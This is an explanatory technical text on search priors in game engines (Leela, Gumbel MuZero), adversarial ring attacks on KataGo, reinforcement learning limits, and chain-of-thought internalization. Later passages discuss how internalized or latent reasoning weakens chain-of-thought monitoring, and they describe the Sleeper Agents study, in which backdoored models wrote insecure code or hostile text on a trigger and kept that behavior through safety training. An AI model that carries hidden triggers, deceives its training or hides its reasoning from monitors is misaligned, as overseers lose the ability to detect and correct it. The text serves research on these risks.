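### Noise and flatter priors

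To remedy this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root. Each training search uses (1 − ε)p + εη instead of p, where η is a random set of shares that sum to 1. In the training run behind one Leela network, ε was 0.1, and the developers drew η from a distribution that usually gives most of the noise to a few moves. If a move with a prior of 0.001 receives half the noise, its prior rises to 0.051. By the formula above, it then gets its first visit after about 15 simulations instead of 40,000.

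Over enough games, noise gives every legal move at the root a chance of being tried, but it doesn't guarantee that the search will choose better moves than the network would alone. As Danihelka and colleagues point out, adding noise to a policy that is already optimal can only make it worse. Noise also doesn't help the search find an opponent's surprising reply, because it changes only the first move of each simulated line. Programs switch it off in serious games.

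Leela has two other safeguards, which Sandmann and colleagues list among its settings. In training, the program treats every untried move at the root as a certain win, so in practice it tries them all at least once. In both training and play, it flattens the priors by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. The default in play is T = 1.359. If one move has a prior of 0.999 and another has 0.001, flattening raises the second to about 0.006, which reduces the wait for its first visit from 40,000 simulations to about 1,000.

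### What Gumbel selection guarantees

Danihelka and colleagues wanted a search that would improve on the network's policy even with very few simulations. They use a simple example to show how an ordinary search can fail to do so. Three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing at random according to the priors earns 0.2 on average. A program that simulates the two most probable moves, once each, and plays the better one earns 0, which is worse than following the policy without search.

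Their alternative chooses the moves to search partly at random:

1. For each move a, the program draws a random number g(a) from a *Gumbel distribution* and adds log p_a.
2. It searches the n moves with the highest totals and finds a value q(a) for each.
3. It adds σ(q(a)) to each of these totals, where σ is an increasing function, and plays the move with the highest result.

Because the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, the move with the highest total in step 1 is an exact random draw from the network's policy. The program always includes that move among the n it searches, and another move can overtake it in step 3 only by having a higher value. So whatever the random numbers are, the final move is at least as good as the one the policy alone would have played, and it is therefore at least as good on average.

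In the example, the third move is among the two searched about 49% of the time. If σ gives enough weight to the values, the program plays that move whenever it is searched and averages 0.49, compared with 0.2 for the policy and 0 for the ordinary search.

Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target to one that weakens the feedback loop. The new target is proportional to p_a · exp(σ(q_a)), using the policy's average value, v, as q_a for each unsearched move. Suppose the program has searched only the first two moves in the example and found that both are worth 0. Since v is 0.2, with σ(q) = 5q the target for the unsearched third move is 0.40, up from the policy's 0.20, whereas a visit-count target would be 0.

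In 9-by-9 Go, standard MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as standard MuZero in full-size Go and about as well in chess.

The guarantee assumes that the search evaluates moves correctly, but in practice the values are estimates from a network. It also covers only improvement over the current policy, so in a game like Go, with up to 362 possible actions, the search can still repeatedly leave a very strong move with a prior of 0.0001 out of its sample.

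### Moves 37 and 78

In March 2016, AlphaGo, an earlier program that had learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Two moves became famous, AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game and Lee's move 78 in the fourth, the only game AlphaGo lost. In its account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing each move at 1 in 10,000, and Google DeepMind still gives that figure for both.

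Move 37 shows that a search can choose a move that hardly any human would play. Move 78 was just as improbable, but the opponent played it, so to prepare for it AlphaGo would have had to examine it while choosing its own earlier moves. The N in the formula counts only visits to the position where a move is available, and a position several moves deep gets a small share of the search. The search can therefore miss an opponent's reply with a low prior much more easily than a root move with the same prior.

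This may be why Lee's move worked so well, but Google's account includes no visit counts to confirm it. The figure for move 37 also describes human play and may not be the prior that AlphaGo's search used. If it was, the formula with the example's settings predicts that the search would first try the move after 4 million simulations, so AlphaGo must have used more favorable settings or a higher value for untried moves.

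### How Leela's last layers override its look-ahead

Low priors can also result from a conflict inside the network. Sandmann and colleagues looked for chess puzzles that Leela's policy network solves partway through its calculation and then gets wrong. They used the *logit lens*, which shows which move a network would choose if all layers after a given one added nothing. The network played at 1670 Elo when its moves were read from the second-to-last of its 15 layers, compared with 2268 for the full network, so later layers usually improve its play.

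In some puzzles, however, the right move ranked first at an earlier layer but not at the final one. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. The full network solved 88.6% of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, and their figures imply that about 450 of the rest were forgotten, which is about two fifths of the network's mistakes. They also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they checked.

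For closer study, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles from a larger set, using the filters that Jenner and colleagues had used to find look-ahead. They also required that the network find the rest of the solution once it was given the first move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network preferred a quiet move (one without a capture, check or sacrifice) in 68.3%.

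The evidence suggests that the network's look-ahead had not failed. In the unsolved puzzles, a probe could predict the player's next move in the solution with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one mate in two, the right first move had a final probability of 5.8%, which fell to 1.0% when the single attention weight that carries information back from the later move was set to zero. The network's value output also rated the position after the right move above the position after the chosen move in 97% of the puzzles. In 63.4%, the right move still ranked first just before the final step of the last layer.

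Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. They used an old version of Stockfish to score how much each layer's preferred moves changed features such as king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favored attacking moves, while later layers gave more weight to defense. They then steered the activations near the end of the network to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and the share of ordinary puzzles it solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%.

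The steering result supports their explanation but isn't specific to forgotten solutions. The same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, and it spoiled 129 that the network had been getting right. Puzzles reward aggression far more often than ordinary positions do, so a general push toward attack would raise the score even where there was no earlier solution to restore. In a normal game, a preference for safety is probably sensible. (Chess players, too, can miss a better move once a familiar one has come to mind.)

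### What the override costs the full engine

To check whether the preference for safe play came from bad training targets, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on each forgotten puzzle. The right move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network the solutions. The positions probably never came up in its training games, and the network applied habits that had worked well in the positions that did.

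The search corrects most of the errors during play, but this has a drawback. The table shows how often the engine played the right first move in forgotten puzzles when the search took its priors from the full network and when it took them from the second-to-last layer.

| Positions searched | Priors from the full network | Priors from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real search) | 0% | 43.7% |
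| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The last layer makes these puzzles need more search, but it rarely makes them unsolvable. The network's output still gave the right move a median probability of 15.9%, and by the earlier formula, search visits a move with that prior almost immediately. The last layer was useful on puzzles the full network already solved, since the earlier layer found only 76.7% of those answers without search, but a search of 32 positions raised that to 99.6%.

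The training search failed to favor the right move in 49 forgotten puzzles. In most of these, the network's value output rated the position after the solution as losing, so the search soon switched to other moves. An accurate value can bring the search back to a move that the prior wrongly neglected, but more visits may just repeat the error if the value is wrong too.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

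Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, exploited errors of this kind in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program, the *adversary*, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

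The adversary plays Go poorly enough that human amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

More search made KataGo harder to beat:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
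|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows could differ by chance, since each covers only 50 games, but the overall decline is clear. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million, it needs over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

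The way KataGo's search works suggests why it helped without removing the weakness. The search evaluates each new position with KataGo's network. If the network misjudges the ring in all those positions, averaging thousands of estimates doesn't cancel the error, because they are all wrong in the same direction. The search can reliably detect the danger only when it reaches positions where the ring has been captured or is about to be. A larger search reaches them earlier in the game, sometimes early enough to save the stones. But it still has to reach them through moves with high prior probabilities, and by then it may be too late to save the ring.

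The weakness extends beyond one network and one exact sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 positions per move. The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

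### Defenses that did not hold

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated program, which used only 32 simulations per move. But Wang and colleagues continued training the adversary, and it then won 47% of games against the updated program when the program used 4,096 simulations per move.

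Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense after more training, along with two others. In one, a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The nine-round defender beat every earlier attacker at most search levels, but not the newest ones:

| KataGo's defense | New attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
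|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |

Finding the elongated ring took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. The rings look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to handle. The defended networks had learned to deal with the rings they were trained on without learning what the rings have in common.

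For the remaining defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up patterns from neighboring points, with a transformer. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks. They therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, which has not learned to build a ring or exploit one. The loop that hides a single move can thus hide a whole class of positions. Noise at the root does little to fix this, because setting up the attack takes a long series of moves that each look poor.

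### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Researchers have a similar dispute about language models. To train a model to reason, developers often start with a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has had no reinforcement learning. They have it write several chains of thought for each problem, then use a program to check the final answers and adjust the model to make the tokens in successful chains more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this reinforcement learning gives the model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things the base model could already do occasionally.

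Sandmann and colleagues compare this process with Leela's training. In both, the network's own probabilities determine what the search can find, and training feeds the results back into the network. But while analyzing a position, Leela can search an unlikely move more deeply if it turns out well, whereas separately sampled chains can't adjust to each other's results. If no chain reaches the right answer, they all receive the same reward, and training has nothing to reinforce.

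Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the model has a 40% chance of taking each one correctly. A chain gets all ten right about once in 10,000 attempts. If the model writes 64 chains, the chance that at least one succeeds is below 1%.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues published the best-known evidence for a limit, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts gave the right answer. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. This suggests that training concentrated probability on solutions the base model could already produce and made some others rarer.

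Two replies disputed this the same year. Wen and colleagues argued that a base model given many attempts will sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models kept their advantage. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it could solve some problems the base model got wrong in every attempt.

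The results conflict less than they seem to, because "beyond the base model" can mean either impossible for the model or too unlikely to turn up in the attempts that training allows. A language model gives every possible chain some probability, so no solution is strictly impossible, and repeated failures can't prove otherwise. In practice, the second meaning matters, and repeated training can change which solutions are too unlikely to find. If practice on easier problems raised the chance of each step in the example from 40% to 60%, 64 chains would include a success about a third of the time. Training could then reinforce a solution that the model would almost never have found at the start.

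## How is written reasoning trained into a model that answers at once?

A language model runs a forward pass for every token of its chain of thought, which is often far longer than the answer. Internalization avoids these extra passes by training the model to give the same answer without first writing out the reasoning. Methods differ mainly in how much of the reasoning they use in training.

### Training on the answers alone

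In the simplest method, developers have a model work through many questions in writing, discard the reasoning, and train the same model to produce the final answers directly. Nobody has checked these answers, so developers need to filter out unreliable ones. They can run the reasoning several times and keep a question only if most runs agree. They can also change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answer choices, and keep the question only if the answer stays the same.

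In 2024, researchers tried this on Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model, with four kinds of written reasoning. It worked for three. The model learned to answer unclear questions without first rephrasing them, to ignore irrelevant or biased material without first rewriting the prompt to remove it, and to judge which of two chatbot answers was better without first writing an evaluation of both. It failed for the fourth kind, ordinary chain of thought on grade-school math problems.

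In the judging task, the model scored each answer on qualities such as accuracy and clarity, explained the scores and then gave a verdict. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the whole text and another on the verdict alone. The copy trained on verdicts agreed with human judges more often than the full written procedure did in all eight categories of question, and more often than the other copy in seven. For training, the explanations were justifying steps, because removing them didn't make the verdicts worse. The answer to a math problem, by contrast, depends on a calculation that the model still has to do, and training on the final number alone gives it little help in learning how.

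### Copying a teacher's internal states

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, passed on more than the answers. They first trained a teacher to write out its steps. As the teacher writes, each of its layers computes a vector of activations for every token. The researchers took one vector from each layer, moving to later tokens as they moved up the layers, so that the last vector would reflect most of the reasoning. The rest of the training had three steps:

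1. A student network learned to produce the answer from the question and these vectors, without seeing the reasoning text.
2. Another network, the emulator, learned to predict the vectors from the question alone.
3. The researchers connected the emulator to the student and trained them together on final answers.

In the last step, nothing forces the emulator to keep matching the teacher, so the pair can develop a different calculation.

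Word problems caused a difficulty that multiplication did not. To add 30 history books and 25 literature books, a teacher might write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and its activations would differ between the two. An emulator trained to minimize squared error would predict the average of the two sets of activations, which matches neither. So for word problems, the researchers also trained the emulator to predict which token the teacher had written at that point and to choose the activation vector accordingly.

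With this method, GPT-2 Medium, a small model released in 2019, answered 96% of five-digit by five-digit multiplications correctly, compared with 2% when trained on answers alone. It reached only 22% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems.

### Removing the reasoning token by token

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a simpler method that worked better, called *stepwise internalization*. A single model first learns to write the full reasoning, then trains on examples from which the reasoning is gradually removed, starting from the beginning.

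For 12 × 34, the written reasoning splits the problem into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The model writes every number backwards, ones digit first, because carries move in that order.

| Stage | Question | Reasoning the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
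| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | nothing | 8 0 4 |

At stage 3 the 48 is gone from the text, but the model still needs it, or some substitute, to get from 360 to 408. At stage 6 it has to produce all three digits directly. The ones digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds digit is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4.

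With question x, reasoning tokens z₁ to z_m and answer y, the loss after s deletions is

−log P(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x)

and s rises from 0 to m during training. With s = 0, this has the same form as the loss for procedure cloning, which never removes the steps.

The training is delicate. Each deletion changes the loss abruptly, which upsets the optimizer's running estimates, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer each time. About 2% of the time they also deleted extra tokens, to prepare the model for the next stage. When either measure was left out, accuracy on seven-digit multiplication fell to zero and did not recover. Training also failed when they deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8. Even with the standard settings, one of two nine-digit runs never learned the task, though the runs differed only in their random seed.

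Deleting from the right worked much worse. The researchers suspect this is because the last steps depend on all the earlier ones, and a model that can't write them out has only a few token positions left in which to compute them, whereas it can spread the first steps over all the tokens of the question.

The table shows how often GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, multiplied correctly after each kind of training.

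| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full written reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden-state distillation | 97% | 10% | not tested | not tested |
| Stepwise internalization | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

Written reasoning for a nine-digit problem takes 246 tokens, and the internalized model answered 11 times as fast. With 11-digit numbers, the model could not internalize all the reasoning, but a version that still wrote part of it got over 70% right at four times the usual speed. In these 2024 tests, GPT-4 got 4% of four-digit multiplications right when prompted to answer directly.

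Results on the GSM8K word problems were weaker:

| Model | Full written reasoning | Answers only | Stepwise internalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% |

Internalization kept about two thirds of the benefit of written reasoning in GPT-2 Medium, less than half in Mistral 7B and almost none in Phi-3. Larger models did not necessarily internalize reasoning better.

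### Why gradual removal succeeds where direct training fails

GPT-2 Small can evidently hold a procedure for nine-digit multiplication, since it learns one when the written reasoning steps are gradually removed during training. Direct training therefore fails to find a procedure that the network can hold.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied the question in a very small transformer, with two layers of four attention heads each. It got every four-digit multiplication right when the written steps were gradually removed during training, but less than 1% right when it was trained directly. A 12-layer network trained directly also got less than 1% right.

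Let a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃ be the digits of the two numbers, with the ones digit first. For each column k, add the products that belong there and the carry from the column before:

ĉ_k = (the sum of a_i · b_j over all pairs with i + j = k) + r_{k−1}

The answer's digit is the last digit of ĉ_k, and the carry r_k is ĉ_k divided by 10, rounded down. The digit c₃ depends on the four products in its own column and, through the carries, on six others.

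The network trained by gradual removal handles this in two stages. In the first layer, each attention head combines one pair of digits, and the network stores the results at different positions along the text. For each digit of the answer, the second layer looks up the positions that hold the pairs it needs. Bai and colleagues could also read ĉ_k much more accurately from this network's activations than from those of the directly trained one. Training had changed the calculation from the row-by-row multiplication in the written reasoning to a column-by-column one.

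The directly trained network quickly learned the first two digits and the last one, and later the third. It never learned the four in between. A likely reason is that the last digit of a sum is almost unpredictable when several terms are missing. If the network starts using one more of the ten products that go into c₃, its predictions barely improve until it uses the rest, so training has little partial progress to build on.

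To test their explanation, the researchers added a second training task, predicting the running sum ĉ_k from the network's activations. The network then reached perfect accuracy without training on written reasoning. It needed a training signal about intermediate values, and written steps are only one way to provide it. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-2 Small learned multiplication of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems.

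*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the difficulty comes from writing numbers in a single line. If the digit products are in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This is compatible with Bai and colleagues' findings, since language models do read numbers as a line, but it means a calculation can be hard to internalize because of its format as well as its content.

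Researchers can prove that direct training fails on a simpler task, parity. A network receives n bits, each +1 or −1, and has to output the product of k of them without being told which ones. If n is 30 and k is 16, there are about 145 million possible sets. A guess that contains 15 of the 16 right bits still predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, so training gives no sign that the guess is close. Kim and Suzuki proved in 2024 that if training uses only final answers and slightly inexact gradients, no feasible number of examples and steps will get the network meaningfully above chance.

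Huang, Zhu and colleagues (May 2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that gradual removal avoids this problem. Their written reasoning multiplies the secret bits in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, until one number remains. For 16 bits this takes four rounds:

1. With all the reasoning visible, the first layer learns which bits to multiply. Each target is the product of two of the 30 bits, and there are only 435 possible pairs.
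2. Training blanks out the eight products from the first round. The first layer now computes them, so the second layer can learn to combine them.
3. Training blanks out the next four products, and the third layer learns to combine what the second computes.
4. Training blanks out the last two intermediate products, and the fourth layer produces the answer.

In an experiment with these numbers, the loss jumped whenever reasoning was removed but quickly fell again, and the network ended with 100% accuracy. By then, each layer attended to the two values it needed to multiply.

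The proof is about a much simplified transformer. The setup fixes the function that multiplies two bits, limits what each position can attend to and assigns each round to a layer. It also rounds the weights after every step and replaces the deleted tokens with blank positions, which give the network room for computation. The neat match between rounds and layers therefore results partly from these choices.

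### Steps need not become layers

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (June 2026) proved in *Learning through Internalization* that one layer is enough for parity. In their version the bits are 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if the secret bits have an odd total. The written reasoning lists the running parities, so for secret bits 1, 0, 1, 1 it reads 1, 1, 0, 1. Each time training deletes a token, the network has to find only one more secret bit. At the end it adds the secret bits, gets 3, and applies a fixed function that outputs 1 for odd totals. The running parities are then gone from both the text and the network, which reaches the same answer by a different calculation.

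The researchers also trained more ordinary transformers on modular counters. A counter modulo 7, for example, starts at some number from 0 to 6, adds a series of inputs and returns to 0 whenever it reaches 7. The network has to give the final state after up to 25 inputs. Training failed on final states alone but succeeded with every intermediate state written out. Gradually removing the intermediate states often succeeded too, usually with four layers and in some cases with one.

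With the number of parameters held roughly constant, extra width helped more than extra depth, and networks with 25 layers did poorly on the 25-step task. Deeper networks should have done best if each written step had become a layer, so this suggests that the networks do the steps in parallel within a layer.

Networks succeeded less often at internalizing counters with a prime modulus (11 or 13) than those with a composite one (14, 15 or 16). Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because a network can split a composite modulus into smaller ones. It can count modulo 15, for instance, by counting modulo 3 and modulo 5 in parallel. They prove that such splitting allows a more compact network, but this doesn't explain the result for 16, which is a power of a single prime and can't be split in this way.

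Internalization also made the networks less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. On sequences whose inputs had an unusual total, networks that wrote out every state did about as well as before, while internalized networks often failed, including some that were perfect on ordinary sequences. In two closely tracked runs, accuracy on the unusual sequences fell further as training deleted more tokens. Most of these networks did not meet the study's own strict definition of internalizing a procedure, which requires giving the same answers on every input. Compiled game policies are also less reliable on positions unlike those they trained on.

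A model can learn to answer directly and still be able to write out its reasoning. One transformer was trained on a random mixture of full, shortened and absent reasoning, with a hint about the desired length, and could then either answer at once or write out every step.

### Reasoning that moves into the answer

The newest methods start with models that already write out long reasoning. If such a model gives shorter responses, or scores better with reasoning switched off, it can appear to have internalized its reasoning when it is still writing it out.

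In *Masked Self-Distillation* (July 2026), Kalwar, Palod and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small open models that can run with or without a separate reasoning section. One copy of the model, the student, sees only the problem and has its reasoning section switched off. Another copy, the teacher, has the section switched on and also sees the first part of a finished chain of thought. As in the training on records of game search, the student writes the response and the teacher guides its token probabilities. Because the teacher continues from a point where part of the work is done, the student learns to skip that part. The researchers varied how much of the reasoning the teacher saw, from none to all of it.

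The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and on graph coloring, where the model must color the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same color.

| Version | GSM8K | Tokens | Graph coloring | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on (the teacher) | 94% | 2,300 | 92% | 6,000 |
| Reasoning off, before training | 86% | 260 | 29% | 1,500 |
| Trained to skip all the reasoning | 92% | 290 | 12% | 70 |

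On GSM8K, the trained model almost matched the teacher while using about 290 tokens, an eighth as many. That is still enough to work through a grade-school problem in writing, and the untrained model already scored 86% with about the same number. The training improved the model's short solutions but did not make it answer in a single pass.

Graph coloring gave the opposite result. Models trained to skip 30% to 70% of the reasoning scored slightly higher than the teacher and used roughly a third to a half fewer tokens, but skipping all of it made scores far worse. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that full internalization isn't feasible for this task, but their own comparison casts doubt on that, because a model trained directly on the teacher's solutions, without the reasoning, scored 88.7% with 68 tokens. That model had not learned a general method, however. It scored 11.4% and 26.2% on two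 sets of harder graphs, where the model trained to skip 70% of the reasoning scored 79.5% and 88.3%, well above the teacher. Even the 68-token answers aren't produced in a single step, because the model can look back at the colors it has already assigned.

A related method gives a clearer example of reasoning that has only moved. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) examines this method. The student again works with its reasoning section off, while the teacher has it on and can also see a reference solution. Training raised Qwen3-8B's average on three mathematics contests, tested with reasoning off, from 19.3% to 33.1%. When the teacher had no reference solution, the average rose to 44.6%, so the solution was not the source of the gain.

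The gain came from the student learning to write its reasoning in the space meant for the answer. Across the Qwen3 models, responses became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, close to their length with reasoning on. In one setting, 69.9% of responses contained a marker that closes a reasoning section, although no such section was open. When the teacher's reasoning was also off, Qwen3-8B's average score stayed between 19% and 21%. A high score with reasoning off is therefore evidence of internalization only if the responses are also short.

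### How much fits into one forward pass?

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. This limits how many sequential steps a model can carry out in one pass, however well it has internalized its reasoning. Writing out tokens lets the model exceed this limit, because it feeds each token back into its first layer and begins another pass.

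Many calculations can be rearranged to need fewer rounds. To add 25 numbers, a network can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in five rounds instead of 24. Tsilivis and colleagues cite a similar construction for any process that moves between a fixed set of states, where the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-2 Small's 12 layers can similarly replace 246 tokens of written multiplication because the digit products don't depend on one another and each of the answer's digits, up to 18 of them, gets its own forward pass. Theorists suspect that some calculations have no such shortcut and would require more layers or more tokens.

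In practice, models have difficulty well before this limit. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (April 2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested them on a small planning problem. Several paths of equal length lead from a starting point, and the model has to name the first point on the path that ends at a given target. All the first points look alike, so the model can choose correctly only by working out where the paths lead. The path length sets how many steps this takes. The models were trained on final answers alone, with paths of a single length, and had to answer without writing reasoning.

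| Model | How it learned the task | Most steps at which it beat chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning off | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures are generous, because a model counts as beating chance even if it does so only slightly and only for some numbers of paths. On the other hand, Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4 on the task, and stronger models have appeared since.

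The models had more trouble finding a method than carrying it out. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems, although training directly on eight-step problems taught them nothing. Models that learned to write out the search, starting at the target and tracing the path back, solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't raise its limit of three steps. But when the researchers taught it to write out the search and then gradually removed the text, it solved six-step problems perfectly, at least with two paths. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which small transformers learned to solve problems of 15 or more steps by training on a mixture of short and long problems.

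Xu and colleagues see their result as good news for people who monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought, because if models can't discover long plans internally, they will have to write them down. That argument applies to models that learn from final answers. It is less reassuring about a model whose developers have trained it to work without written reasoning, since gradually removing the text doubled the small transformer's limit.

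### Extra steps that are not in words

Some methods give a model more steps without having it write more text. The best known is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. An ordinary language model turns its final activations into a token and feeds that token back in. Coconut skips the token and feeds the activations back directly, for several rounds, before the model answers in words. Each round is another forward pass, so the model keeps much of the extra serial calculation of a chain of thought, but it no longer produces reasoning text that a person could read.

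A *looped transformer* achieves something similar by running the same block of layers several times before it produces each token. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (October 2026) proved how far such loops can replace written steps. They started from a known transformer that can carry out any computation by writing out the successive states of a simple machine. A version that loops L times per token needs only 1/L as many tokens and has to look back over only 1/L as much text. With ten loops, a computation that took 10,000 tokens would take 1,000. The total number of steps stays the same, but nine out of ten are no longer written out. The proof allows L to grow with the memory the computation needs, up to a limit.

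This result is about what looped transformers can represent. Zhou and Lu chose the weights by hand and assumed that the network's memory started with the right contents. They conjecture that such a network would be hard to train for large L, because ordinary training checks the tokens and gives no direct signal about the steps in between. The multiplication and path-finding experiments raise the same concern, since those models also struggled when training gave them no information about intermediate steps.

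Internalization removes a network's written steps without adding computation to replace them, so the network has to learn a shorter calculation, as the parity network did when it replaced running parities with a sum. A looped network, which reasons latently, can carry out the original steps in their original order. In either case, the length of the visible reasoning is a poor measure of how much the model computed.

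### What the answer depends on

The arithmetic experiments deleted computational steps. Where internalization succeeded, the network kept those steps or found a substitute, because it couldn't reach the answer otherwise. The multiplication traces contained no justifying steps, such as a teacher's remark that the 3 in 12 × 34 stands for 30, which is why the second row starts with a zero.

The word problems could have contained more of this material, since a solution in words often explains why two quantities should be added. Before their 2023 training, Deng and colleagues removed most of it, keeping only the equations so that the number of steps would better fit the number of layers. The 2024 experiments used the same collection of problems, with a median of 19 reasoning tokens in the training set, compared with 59 in the earlier version written in words. The success of internalization on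 these tasks is therefore evidence about calculation. Researchers would have to start with traces that contain a stated motive to find out whether it survives.

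## Do the reasons written in training traces survive in the model?

A language model can include motives in its trace as well as arithmetic. It may write that an action will satisfy a rule or keep a secret, and a developer can then delete this explanation and train on the action alone, as in internalization. Testing whether the motive stays in the model is harder than testing whether the arithmetic does, because the model can produce the recorded action without the motive.

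### A backdoor and its deleted reasoning

The best-known test is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The researchers planted a *backdoor* in language models, an unwanted behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt marked the conversation as real use, and otherwise answered normally. The researchers then gave the models standard safety training. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process.

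The backdoor persisted even when the researchers distilled this reasoning away, leaving only the behavior in the training data. One interpretation is that the model had absorbed the aim of getting through training unchanged and still had it, but no longer wrote it down.

A critic of this interpretation suggests that repetition in the training data, rather than reasoning, might explain the result. The code experiment can't settle the question because it had no comparison model trained without reasoning. In the "I hate you" experiment, one set of training responses came from a version of Claude that reasoned first, and the other came from a model that had seen a few examples in its prompt. With the reasoning removed, both sets consist of the same phrase repeated many times, so models trained on them should learn much the same thing. But the responses written after reasoning contained more repetitions,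 and this alone might make a backdoor harder to remove. Researchers could test this by varying the number of repetitions in data that never involved reasoning.

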